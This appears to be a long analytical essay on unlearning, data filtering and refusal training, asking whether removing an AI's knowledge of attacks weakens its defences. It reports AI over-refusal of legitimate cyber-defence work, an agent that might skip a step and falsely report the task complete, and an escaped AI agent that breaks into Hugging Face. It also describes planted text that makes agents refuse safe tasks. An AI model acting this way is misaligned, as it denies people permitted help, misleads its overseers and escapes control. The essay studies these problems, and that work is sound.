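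*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that handle pictures as well as text. It also raises the untested possibility that unlearning pictures of weapons would make a model worse at recognising similar-looking tools.

The ability most similar to a harmful skill is often the same skill put to good use. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether unlearning can separate the two, using 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The pairs cover 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, disinformation and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access. The harmful examples came from an existing collection of answers by the language model GPT-3.5, and a newer model, GPT-5, wrote a harmless counterpart to each. The researchers trained models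 on both halves of each pair and then tried to unlearn the harmful half. They scored each model by subtracting its harmfulness on harmful questions from its helpfulness on harmless ones.

The best unlearning method scored 0.31 on Llama 3.1, while a version trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62. A model could learn the good use without the bad one, but unlearning got only halfway to that result. Training a model on harmless examples during unlearning, to protect what it learned from them, doesn't guarantee that it keeps it. Gradient ascent was especially damaging. Despite this training, Llama's helpfulness score fell from 0.59 to 0.22, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 0.52 to 0.08, below the 0.33 it had scored before it saw any of the examples.

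These results may be somewhat pessimistic, because Kale and Harris used the same settings throughout instead of tuning each method. Larger models also seem to do better. With representation misdirection, the separation score rose from 0.26 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 for one with 32 billion.

Which concepts were hardest to separate depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts in the smallest Qwen model for three of the four methods, but among the three worst in Llama for all four. So a mind planning to edit itself can't assume that a subject that survived in another mind will survive in its own.

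### Containing the damage

The experiments suggest several ways to limit the damage. One is to give the model something sensible to predict in place of what it forgets. Dolgova and Stich trained a small second classifier only on the retained pictures most similar to the forgotten couches, then used its guesses as new labels for the forgotten couches. The edited model recognised 97.4% of the remaining training couches, compared with 66.6% under gradient ascent. Xu and colleagues gave extra weight in training to the retained facts nearest the forget set. In one version of their method, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7, though the original model had scored 87.6.

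*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies the projection from the worked example to real networks. The method runs harmless questions from ConceptGuard through a model, finds the directions in which its activations vary most, and blocks weight changes along those directions. In the edited layers, 8% of the dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation on harmless questions, which left the other 92% free for unlearning.

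The forgetting was nevertheless modest on most models. Ronchetti measured it with a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. With the version of the method that trains the model, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on Qwen3.5 and from 41.1% to 40.6% on Gemma 3. It fell much further on Granite 4.2, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but that model's MMLU score also dropped from 52.4% to 32.3%. The linear example suggests that free directions help only if the forgotten material uses them, and hazardous and harmless cybersecurity knowledge may use much the same ones.

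After the edit, Qwen3.5 complied with 3.9% of harmful requests, down from 22.5%, and still complied with every harmless request in the test. Ronchetti acknowledges that the edit mainly steered the model towards refusing and did not erase the facts. The result on harmless requests is also weaker than it looks, because the test counted whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. An edit without any projection caused no drop in compliance with harmless requests either, so this result is not evidence that the projection protected anything.

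Data filtering contains the damage better because the developer never has to reverse anything the model has learned. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in the linear case, leaving one of n items out of training changes the expected squared error on a retained item by an amount that shrinks like 1/n², whereas the damage from gradient ascent doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. The proof covers only the removal of a single item, and removing a whole subject could do more damage, but experiments on language models are encouraging.

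*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without material related to biological threats. The filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models did worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, so they had enough general skill to reason about a subject that was mostly absent from their training.

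In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained pairs of models, one with and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered model showed no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology.

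This may be partly because the filter removed so little hazardous knowledge. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main losses were in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found a small loss in biology. Filtering therefore seems to reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects but not eliminate it.

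Chen and colleagues suggest that developers might also filter out research papers on how an AI could deceive or sabotage people. They didn't test this, but it is close to what the hospital's purchasing mind wants. Deception would probably be harder to filter than weapons research, since it also appears in novels, court reports and advice about family conflict.

### Auditing before the edit

The purchasing mind can't filter its training data after it has been trained. Unless it accepts a newly trained mind in its place, it has to edit the knowledge it already has and decide beforehand what to protect.

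Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage from each edit using only information available beforehand. For each forget set and each body of text on which the model's performance might suffer, they calculated 80 features, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and how similar the two were in meaning. They then fitted simple statistical models to the results of 90 earlier edits to learn how these features related to the damage. The most useful single feature was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the other text, with greater distance predicting less damage.

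When tested on a topic absent from their training data, the best statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried three kinds of statistical model and the best one differed from case to case. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the forecasts ranked the risks, giving rank correlations (1 is a perfect ranking) as high as 0.93 in one place but only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama in another. An editor could use the forecasts to decide where to look first, but not to establish that an edit is safe. The statistical models also had to be trained on examples of damage, so a mind that wanted similar forecasts would have to damage dozens of copies of itself, or borrow results from other minds that might be organised differently.

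Even an accurate forecast covers only the subjects somebody thinks to ask about. The purchasing mind would probably list contract law, auditing and fraud detection. It might not list its knowledge that hospital wards ask for more gloves than they need to avoid running short, because it has always thought of this as how wards order gloves, not as deception. After the edit, it might believe every request and fill the storeroom. It could count the surplus, but might attribute it to having fewer patients.

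The edited mind may not notice such a gap, so the audit has to start before the edit and keep an intact original for comparison, as Ko and colleagues did. Besides its tests on contracts and forgery, the purchasing mind should write questions on randomly chosen subjects that seem unrelated to deception. The original could then search an edited copy for failures that nobody predicted. If it revised the edit to fix any, it would have to search again, since repairs can open new gaps.

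All this takes time, and the original has to keep its ability to plan deceptions until the search is over. An operator who punishes every deceptive plan would have to suspend the punishment during the audit, or the mind would have a strong reason to skip the audit.

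## What refusal training takes from defenders

Refusal training, unlike unlearning, leaves a model's knowledge in place, so it is the closest working analogue of an aversion to a line of thought. It also burdens people who defend computer networks, because their work is largely asking about attacks.

### How a refusal attaches to words

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The examples don't mark which feature of a request made it harmful. If every harmful example has both a malicious purpose and the word "exploit", and no harmless example has either, the word predicts refusal just as accurately as the purpose does.

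A toy model shows what follows. Suppose the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering) are

b + wW + mM

where W is 1 if the request contains an attack word, M is 1 if its purpose is malicious, and b, w and m are learned weights. W and M always match in the training examples, so gradient descent starting from zero changes w and m equally. It might end at b = −4 and w = m = 4. The model then refuses 98% of the harmful examples and 2% of the harmless ones. But a defender's request has the word without the malice, so its log-odds are 0 and the model refuses it half the time. Purpose is also harder to read than a word. If the model ends with w = 6 and m = 2 instead, it does exactly as well in training and refuses the defender 88% of the time.

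*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and calls the remaining wording a refusal trigger. In "write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car", the trigger might be "write a step-by-step guide to". Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal representations than those they answered.

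### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at a sanctioned event. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), all from 2024.

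The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. When a request contained one of 11 attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", the refusal rate was 30.5%, which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, which uses little attack vocabulary.

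The models refused students' requests more often when they mentioned authorization, the competition or the "blue team" (the defending side), at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers had a language model rewrite such requests without those signals, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because the paper describes rewriting refused requests, and a model sometimes answers a request on the second attempt after refusing it on the first. The highest rate in the study, 50.0%, was for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

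Attack words seem to explain only a small part of the problem. About 120 requests contained one, and these accounted for about 37 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from attack words and authorization signals alone, they scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. So the models were mostly reacting to how similar defensive requests were in meaning to offensive ones. Avoiding the eleven attack words would therefore do little to help a student who asks how a piece of malware survives a reboot, because someone who wants to write malware would ask a similar question.

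The exact rates are uncertain. Software detected refusals by looking for set phrases, and a check against human judgement implies that about a third of the answers it flagged weren't refusals. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which can be a good answer to someone asking about a suspicious file, so the malware figure may be especially inflated. The requests with and without attack words were also different requests, which may differ in more than vocabulary, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent". Some refusals were defensible, such as when a student asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, which an attacker would also want.

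Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. The study therefore doesn't show that refusals made any team lose.

### A refusal during a real attack

A clearer case of harm came in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models. Log analysis was the one task that the models in the competition never refused, but here the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

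Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Bianco (2026) is more critical in *The safety penalty*, a commentary published by the security group Cisco Talos. He identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test with its safeguards deliberately removed, and points out that most organisations couldn't have changed models so quickly in a crisis. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are now pushing security companies to build products around several models, including ones they host themselves.

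### Whether newer models refuse less

The models in the competition study are now old. In August 2026, Jordan sent six newer models 7,664 requests from ten public benchmarks (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. The table gives refusal rates on three of the benchmarks, whose requests look unsafe but are ones the benchmarks' makers consider harmless.

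| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models now rarely fail XSTest, the oldest of the three collections (2023), but they still refuse many requests in the two later, harder ones. The figures for Opus 5 exclude requests that the provider's separate classifier stopped before or during the answer. That classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard and 13.0% of FalseReject, and accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals in the study.

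A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model could achieve it by answering everything. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models protein-design requests in matched groups of three. The task stayed the same within each group, while the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They scored each model by

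J = (share refused in the riskiest tier) − (share refused in the harmless tier),

so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', with no improvement in catching risky requests.

Even this score can penalise defensive work. One request in the riskiest tier asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might serve as an antidote, but the score counts refusing to help design it as good judgement.

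Newer models mostly avoid the crude mistakes, but there is no clear trend on requests close to a dangerous subject, which are the kind defenders make. Bianco thinks the problem is getting worse in cybersecurity because the newest models are more skilled and have tighter safeguards. He gives no refusal rates to support this, though he urges security teams to start recording their own.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

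Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning about subjects unrelated to harm, an effect researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. If performance stays the same or improves, there is no tax.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that refusal training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short stock thought and a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason at length. Fine-tuning on a different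 set of 1,000 safety examples, with long reasoning before each answer, lowered accuracy only to 56.3% but left the rate of harmful answers at 30.8%.

The larger loss resembles Orwell's crimestop, as if a habit of cutting thoughts short had spread from forbidden questions to algebra. But the length of the examples may have mattered more than their content. The experiment can't rule out that a thousand curt answers about a harmless topic, such as cake, would have done similar damage.

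One model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only about one point on a difficult science test, from 55.6% to 54.5%, after training on the longer examples. It also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the examples did little damage because a related DeepSeek model had written them, so they resembled what the distilled model would have written anyway.

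*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites safety examples to match the model's own style before training. This improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of short refusals that Huang and colleagues used, while maintaining safety. The further the examples were from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability the model lost. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how developers teach restraint rather than from restraint itself. Some loss may remain, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies did not fully eliminate it.

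These experiments compare training methods and don't measure how much reasoning the latest commercial models lost. That would require scores from the same models before their safety training.

### From refusing others to refusing oneself

A refusal withholds help from someone else, while an aversion stops the mind from doing its own analysis. If a supplier asks a hospital's purchasing mind to draft a false invoice, the mind can refuse without harming the hospital. But the hospital may pay for equipment that never arrives if the mind avoids thinking about how a supplier might fake a delivery.

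Many refusals are weak evidence that a model is averse to thinking about a subject. When a provider's classifier blocks a request, the model's own reasoning plays no part. Even when the model itself refuses, it may be willing to think about the subject. Jordan took 265 requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and Jordan rewrote it to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. In 263 cases, the model no longer refused in any of four attempts. Chance alone would have produced about 29 such cases.

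A refusal can even help a defender. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes treating a model's safeguards as a clue that there may be a flaw to investigate. To refuse in this way, the model must recognize the possible flaw at least roughly, but the refusal doesn't show the defender what the flaw is or how to fix it.

Refusal is better evidence about aversion when the refused step is part of the model's own work. Suppose an autonomous agent has to detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the system. If it won't analyse the malware, it has nothing to guide the hardening. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could fail silently and report the task complete. Refusal rates could understate the loss to a mind with an aversion, because people who are refused can rephrase the request or, like Hugging Face, switch models,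 whereas the mind can't switch to another mind unless someone provides one.

The comparison is also closer when training changes the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. The short stock thoughts in Huang and colleagues' examples changed that reasoning directly. In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, the blogger simeon_c (2026) argues that this may also happen indirectly, because a model that can resist persistent and sophisticated attempts to extract forbidden help will become paranoid about anything remotely connected with it. He offers this as an interpretation of one incident, without measurements. To test it directly, researchers could show a model evidence of an attack before and after refusal training, ask only what had happened, and compare its diagnoses.

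### Judging intent instead of wording

Supporters of refusal training can reply that these losses are a reason to improve refusals. In the toy model, a developer could add examples in which defenders use attack words and get helpful answers. Training would then shift weight from the attack word to the purpose of the request. With b = −4, w = 0 and m = 8, the model still refuses 98% of malicious requests but now refuses only 2% of defenders' requests.

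This works only if the model can tell what the purpose is, and anyone can type "I'm authorized". In the competition, roughly one request in 18 included a signal of this kind. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests come from defenders and 100 from attackers, and that 50 of the defenders and 30 of the attackers claim authorization. Attackers then make 10% of all requests but 37.5% of those that claim authorization. In this example, a model is right to become more suspicious when it reads the claim, but its suspicion also falls on the 50 defenders who made the claim honestly.

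A credential that attackers can't easily copy would be more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified security professionals models that refuse less, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Users complain that even after verification, the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

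Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that text planted in the material an agent reads can make it refuse safe tasks. Having the agent check where a warning came from can help, but the results vary by model and setting. A dishonest supplier could try this on the purchasing mind by covering a forged delivery note with warnings about fraud, hoping the mind would stop reading.

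Unlike a model that answers strangers, the mind doesn't have to guess the purpose of its own reasoning. It could learn to allow thoughts about deception when it is checking an invoice and to stop when it starts planning a deception of its own. But it has to follow a thought some way before it can tell which it is doing, and its operator punishes it for working out a deception, whatever the purpose. Better judgement in the mind won't prevent the loss unless the operator also learns to tell the two apart.

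## The argument that removing knowledge of attacks removes the defence

The hospital's purchasing mind needs to reason about deception because people may try to deceive it. Writers have made the same point about human beings since antiquity, usually while arguing about how to educate the young or what to let people read. They have disagreed about how a good person should learn about evil.

### Plato, Bacon and Milton

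In Plato's *Republic*, as Socrates and Glaucon design an ideal city, Glaucon suggests that good judges, like good doctors, will be those who have dealt with all sorts of people. Socrates agrees about doctors, who treat the body with the mind and so can even benefit from having been ill themselves. But a judge, he says, governs other minds with his own, and a youth spent among criminals could damage it.

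Socrates admits that good people who had a sheltered upbringing are easily deceived when they are young, because they have no patterns in themselves that match the feelings of the bad. So he wants judges to be old, and to have learned about injustice late, by studying it in others. A man who has committed many crimes is shrewd among other criminals because he judges them by himself, but he looks stupid among good people, since he suspects them for no reason and can't recognise an honest character.

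Plato concludes that a virtuous person can learn to understand vice, but a vicious person can never understand virtue. He gives little evidence that the virtuous can learn this. In the notes to his translation, Paul Shorey quotes the novelist George Eliot, who thought that the higher nature gains this understanding only "by a good deal of hard experience".

Bacon, in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), called for a serious book on the frauds of each profession, complaining that the existing ones were mostly satires. He compared deceit to the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills anyone it sees first but dies if the person sees it first. He thanked Machiavelli for describing what people do instead of what they ought to do, because nobody can combine the wisdom of the serpent with the innocence of the dove without knowing everything about the serpent. Without that knowledge, he wrote,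 "virtue lieth open and unfenced". He added that the wicked mistake honesty for simple-mindedness, so they won't listen to a reformer until he shows that he understands their opinions.

Bacon's handbook would teach fraud as well as expose it. Machiavelli thought a prince must learn how not to be good and use this knowledge when necessary, whereas Bacon wanted the same knowledge to find and remove corruption (Hurley 1998, *Describing Machiavel*). Hurley traces Bacon's reasoning to a humanist exercise in which students argued both sides of a question to learn to anticipate an opponent.

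In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton argued against a law that required a licence for every book. He said that bad books help a careful reader "to discover, to confute, to forewarn, and to illustrate". He refused to praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that has never faced its opponent, and he thought that someone who rejects vice without knowing what it offers has only a "blank virtue". He also believed that virtue and sin are made of the same material, so removing that material would remove both.

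Much of this is about resisting one's own temptations, not catching a dishonest supplier. A person could be immune to every bribe and still fail to notice when a colleague takes one. Milton also wrote that the theologian Arminius picked up an anonymous discourse to refute it and was "perverted" by reading it. Milton used the story to show that censors would be at risk too, but it also counts against his own argument, because it shows that studying an attack can expose the defender to it.

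### Sheltered models

The argument reappeared when developers began deciding what text to train language models on. In *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), Jeff Wu, who worked on fine-tuning models, considered how to stop a model from writing racist essays. A developer could filter racist documents out of the pretraining data, or leave them in and fine-tune the model to argue against racist claims. Wu preferred fine-tuning in principle. In what he called a very imperfect analogy, he argued that parents who want to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, not shelter the child from it.

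Wu conceded that filtering was easier, but predicted that it would work less well as models improved, because a better model could infer the intent behind a racist essay without having read one. He expected fine-tuning to work better, because the model would need fewer examples to learn the values its developers wanted. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering held up well for technical facts about biological threats, which are harder to infer than an attitude. Its models were fairly small, though, so its results don't show what happens as models improve.

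In a later forum discussion, one commenter was more worried about the model's own safety, arguing that a model taught only harmless information would be like a rabbit, unable to protect itself from predators. A reply suggested showing the model labelled examples of good and bad behaviour so that it could tell them apart. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a related method, which trains a model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse when the marker is absent. The operator's software inserts the marker where users can't. The paper acknowledges that the dangerous knowledge remains available to anyone who gets around this arrangement.

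The attack on Hugging Face gave the argument a wider audience. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers ignore guardrails and "defenders need the same capabilities". Delangue's business depends on open models, and his claim goes further than the incident supports, because his staff needed a model that would read and explain attack commands, not one that would break into anything.

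### The premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. To resist an attack, a mind has to recognise it.
2. To recognise an attack, the mind needs a model of it.
3. That model uses the reasoning needed to carry out the attack.
4. Excision removes that reasoning.

If all four are true, a mind that excises a kind of attack can't resist it. But each is open to a serious objection.

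A mind can resist an attack without recognising it. A hospital that counts every box before paying will defeat most suppliers who bill for missing goods, even if nobody at the hospital has ever thought about fraud. Hugging Face used some measures of this kind. Besides replacing the passwords and other credentials that the attacker had reached, it began replacing others as a precaution. Someone usually has to know about an attack to design a good precaution, but the mind that follows the precaution doesn't need to. The main weakness of such rules is that a supplier can look for whatever they leave out, for example by filling the right number of boxes with the wrong gloves.

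Whether a mind must recognise an attack to resist it depends partly on what "resisting" means. If it means responding to an attack as an attack, recognition is required by definition. If it means avoiding harm, how often a mind can do so without recognising attacks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the attackers.

A clerk who has handled thousands of genuine delivery notes may spot a forgery because the paper is too thin. She needs to know genuine notes well, but she may have no idea how or why someone would fake one. Computer security relies heavily on this kind of anomaly detection. At Hugging Face, an automated system sorted security signals from routine noise, and a pattern among the signals revealed a break-in. This isn't a clean counterexample to the argument, because the system used language models that had probably been trained on a lot of text about break-ins. A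 better test is to leave a subject out of models' training and see whether they can still recognise it.

**Understanding without being able to attack.** The third premise is about ability, so a counterexample would need to be someone who is good at recognising burglary but bad at planning it. Plato's judge, who understands crime without being a criminal, probably doesn't qualify. Plato was concerned with the judge's character, and a judge who understands how burglars choose houses could probably choose one himself. He holds back because he doesn't want to rob anyone.

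Recent language models come closer to this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Models earned some credit for crashing a program through a memory error and full marks for taking control of what the program did next. Opus 5 earned some credit on 79.4% of targets, close to the 80% for Mythos 5, a model with stronger cyber skills. But Opus 5 took full control of only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In another test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221.

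One mind can therefore be much worse than another at attacking but almost as good at finding weaknesses. This doesn't show that a mind could still find weaknesses if it lost all ability to attack. Both models had plenty of attacking skill, and the test counted a flaw as found only if the model could cause a crash, which is the beginning of an attack.

Other results favour the premise. Opus 5, which Anthropic didn't deliberately train on cybersecurity, produced 99 complete attacks on a third test, compared with 2 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed similar gains in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and wrote that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively weakening cyber skills while training Opus 4.7. The company's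 safeguards for Opus 5 depend instead on the material the model works on. They let users look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

An excision can leave a mind exposed even if it only suppresses the reasoning, or if a prompt can bring the reasoning back, although the argument's last premise then seems to fail. A mind that refuses to think about fraud is exposed for as long as it refuses, and a filtered model might be able to follow an explanation of a fraud but never ask for one.

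Removing knowledge may also fail to remove the inclination to misuse it. Milton wrote that a covetous man who loses all his treasure is still covetous. *Deep Ignorance* notes that filtering seems insufficient to suppress harmful tendencies, such as producing toxic text, even where it removes knowledge. A purchasing mind that lost its knowledge of fraud but kept some inclination to cheat might still attempt crude deceptions while failing to detect skilful ones used against it.

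One possible remedy is to teach the mind about an attack only when it needs to know, much as Plato's judge learns about injustice late in life. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. Its method lets a developer keep both a safer version of the model and a complete one for trusted people, such as those working on defence against biological attacks. The experiments removed harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as a model's Spanish, so they don't show how well a defender would do with either version.

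All these disputes are empirical, except the one over what counts as resisting. Most of the objections also depend on the word "requires". If a model of an attack merely helps a mind to recognise it, and some of the reasoning behind that model is also useful for attacking, then excision will weaken the defence but may not destroy it. That conclusion is much easier to support, but it leaves open how large the loss is.

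### Two suspicious invoices

A small calculation shows how a missing hypothesis can mislead a mind that otherwise reasons perfectly. Suppose the hospital has a new supplier. Before any invoices arrive, the probability is 0.90 that the supplier is honest and careful, 0.08 that it is honest but often mistaken, and 0.02 that it is deceiving. The chance that an invoice contains an error in the supplier's favour is 0.01 for the careful supplier, 0.125 for the mistaken one and 0.8 for the deceiver. Assume that errors on different invoices are independent for each type of supplier.

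The first two invoices both contain such errors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis H after seeing the evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses the mind considers.

| Supplier | Prior | Chance of two errors | Prior × chance | Full mind's belief | Belief without the deceit hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
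| Honest | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Mistaken | 0.08 | 0.015625 | 0.00125 | 8.8% | 93.3% |
| Deceiving | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.01280 | 90.5% | not considered |

A mind that considers all three hypotheses now puts about 91% on deceit, while one that can't consider deceit has to divide all its probability between the other two and puts about 93% on an honest mistake. A third error raises that 93% to over 99%, and the mind might respond by sending the supplier advice about arithmetic.

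The second mind has one clue that something is wrong, which is how improbable it finds the evidence. The full mind's P(E) is 0.01414, so it expected to see two such errors in about 1 case in 71. The second mind's priors, rescaled to add up to 1, are about 0.918 and 0.082, which makes its P(E) about 0.00137, or 1 in 730. That is roughly a tenth of the full mind's figure, so the second mind could treat the low probability as a warning even though it can't explain the evidence.

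In this example it would be a good alarm. Of 100,000 new suppliers, 2,000 would be deceivers, and 1,280 of them would make errors in their own favour on both of the first two invoices, compared with only 134 of the other suppliers. If the mind called a person whenever it saw two such errors, that person would find a deceiver about 91% of the time, although the mind would not know why its calls were so useful.

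Real alarms are harder to set because any long record is improbable in its details, so the mind has to know how surprising ordinary records are. A patient deceiver could also stay below the threshold. If deceivers padded invoices only as often as careless suppliers make mistakes, 1.6% of them would set off the alarm with their first two invoices, instead of 64%. The full mind would have trouble too, but after two errors it would still assign deceit a 19% probability and could look for other signs.

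The alarm also depends on which errors the mind records. Someone who suspects cheating would naturally track errors in the supplier's favour, but a mind that has never considered cheating might count all errors together. If honest errors favour each side equally often, an honest supplier makes twice as many errors in total as errors in its own favour. Two errors in a row would then have a probability of about 1 in 183, and would surprise the mind much less. So excision could weaken the alarm by changing what the mind pays attention to.

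A crude substitute for the missing hypothesis would help a great deal. Suppose the mind assigns the spare 0.02 to "something I don't understand", and assumes that such a supplier has a 50% chance of making an error in its own favour on any invoice. After two errors, the mind gives this hypothesis a probability of 79%. This coarse recognition is enough to stop a payment, though the mind still doesn't know to check the delivery notes for forged signatures.

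Plato's criminal has the opposite fault. If he starts out 50% sure that any supplier is a cheat, a single error makes him 98% sure, while the full mind would be only 46% sure. Knowing about deceit protects the hospital only if the mind also has a reasonable idea of how common deceit is. Otherwise the mind may drive away honest suppliers.

### Noticing, identifying and countering

Defence involves at least three tasks, though the argument often treats it as a single ability. A defender has to notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, and counter it, and removing knowledge of attacks could affect each task differently. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) divides defence similarly when it describes helping defenders "detect, analyze, and remediate" flaws.

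Of the defender's tasks, noticing an attack depends least on knowledge of attacks, because a good knowledge of normal life is often enough. The mind without the deceit hypothesis could still notice the two invoices because they would surprise it. Bacon's basilisk is mostly about this task, since the person who sees the basilisk first survives. But a skilled deceiver tries to make everything look normal, so a defender may need to know what to look for to notice anything.

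Identifying depends much more on understanding the attacker. At Hugging Face, this meant working through the log to reconstruct the order of events, find which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. A decoy makes sense only as an attempt to mislead investigators, so an analyst with no concept of misleading anyone would see it as more damage to repair. The commercial models' safeguards hindered the work at this stage, after the company had noticed the intrusion.

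An attack can be easy to counter even when it is hard to identify. A company that doesn't know which passwords an intruder stole can replace all of them, and a hospital that doesn't understand its supplier can change suppliers. Such remedies tend to use more resources than precise ones, and they sometimes hurt the wrong people. If the purchasing mind cancels every contract that surprises it, it will lose some honest suppliers who had a bad month.

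Defending against an attack is harder when the attacker can respond. Suppose the mind starts counting boxes, and the supplier starts sending boxes half full of old newspapers. The mind can open the boxes next time, but the hospital has already paid for this shipment. To anticipate the change, the mind would have to ask what it would do in the supplier's place once someone had started counting, which is the reasoning it removed. Whether a mind trained to behave well can still make such predictions about others is a separate empirical question. The purchasing mind could ask someone else to think like the supplier, as long as it noticed in time that it needed to.

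## Whether a model can recognise what it was never taught

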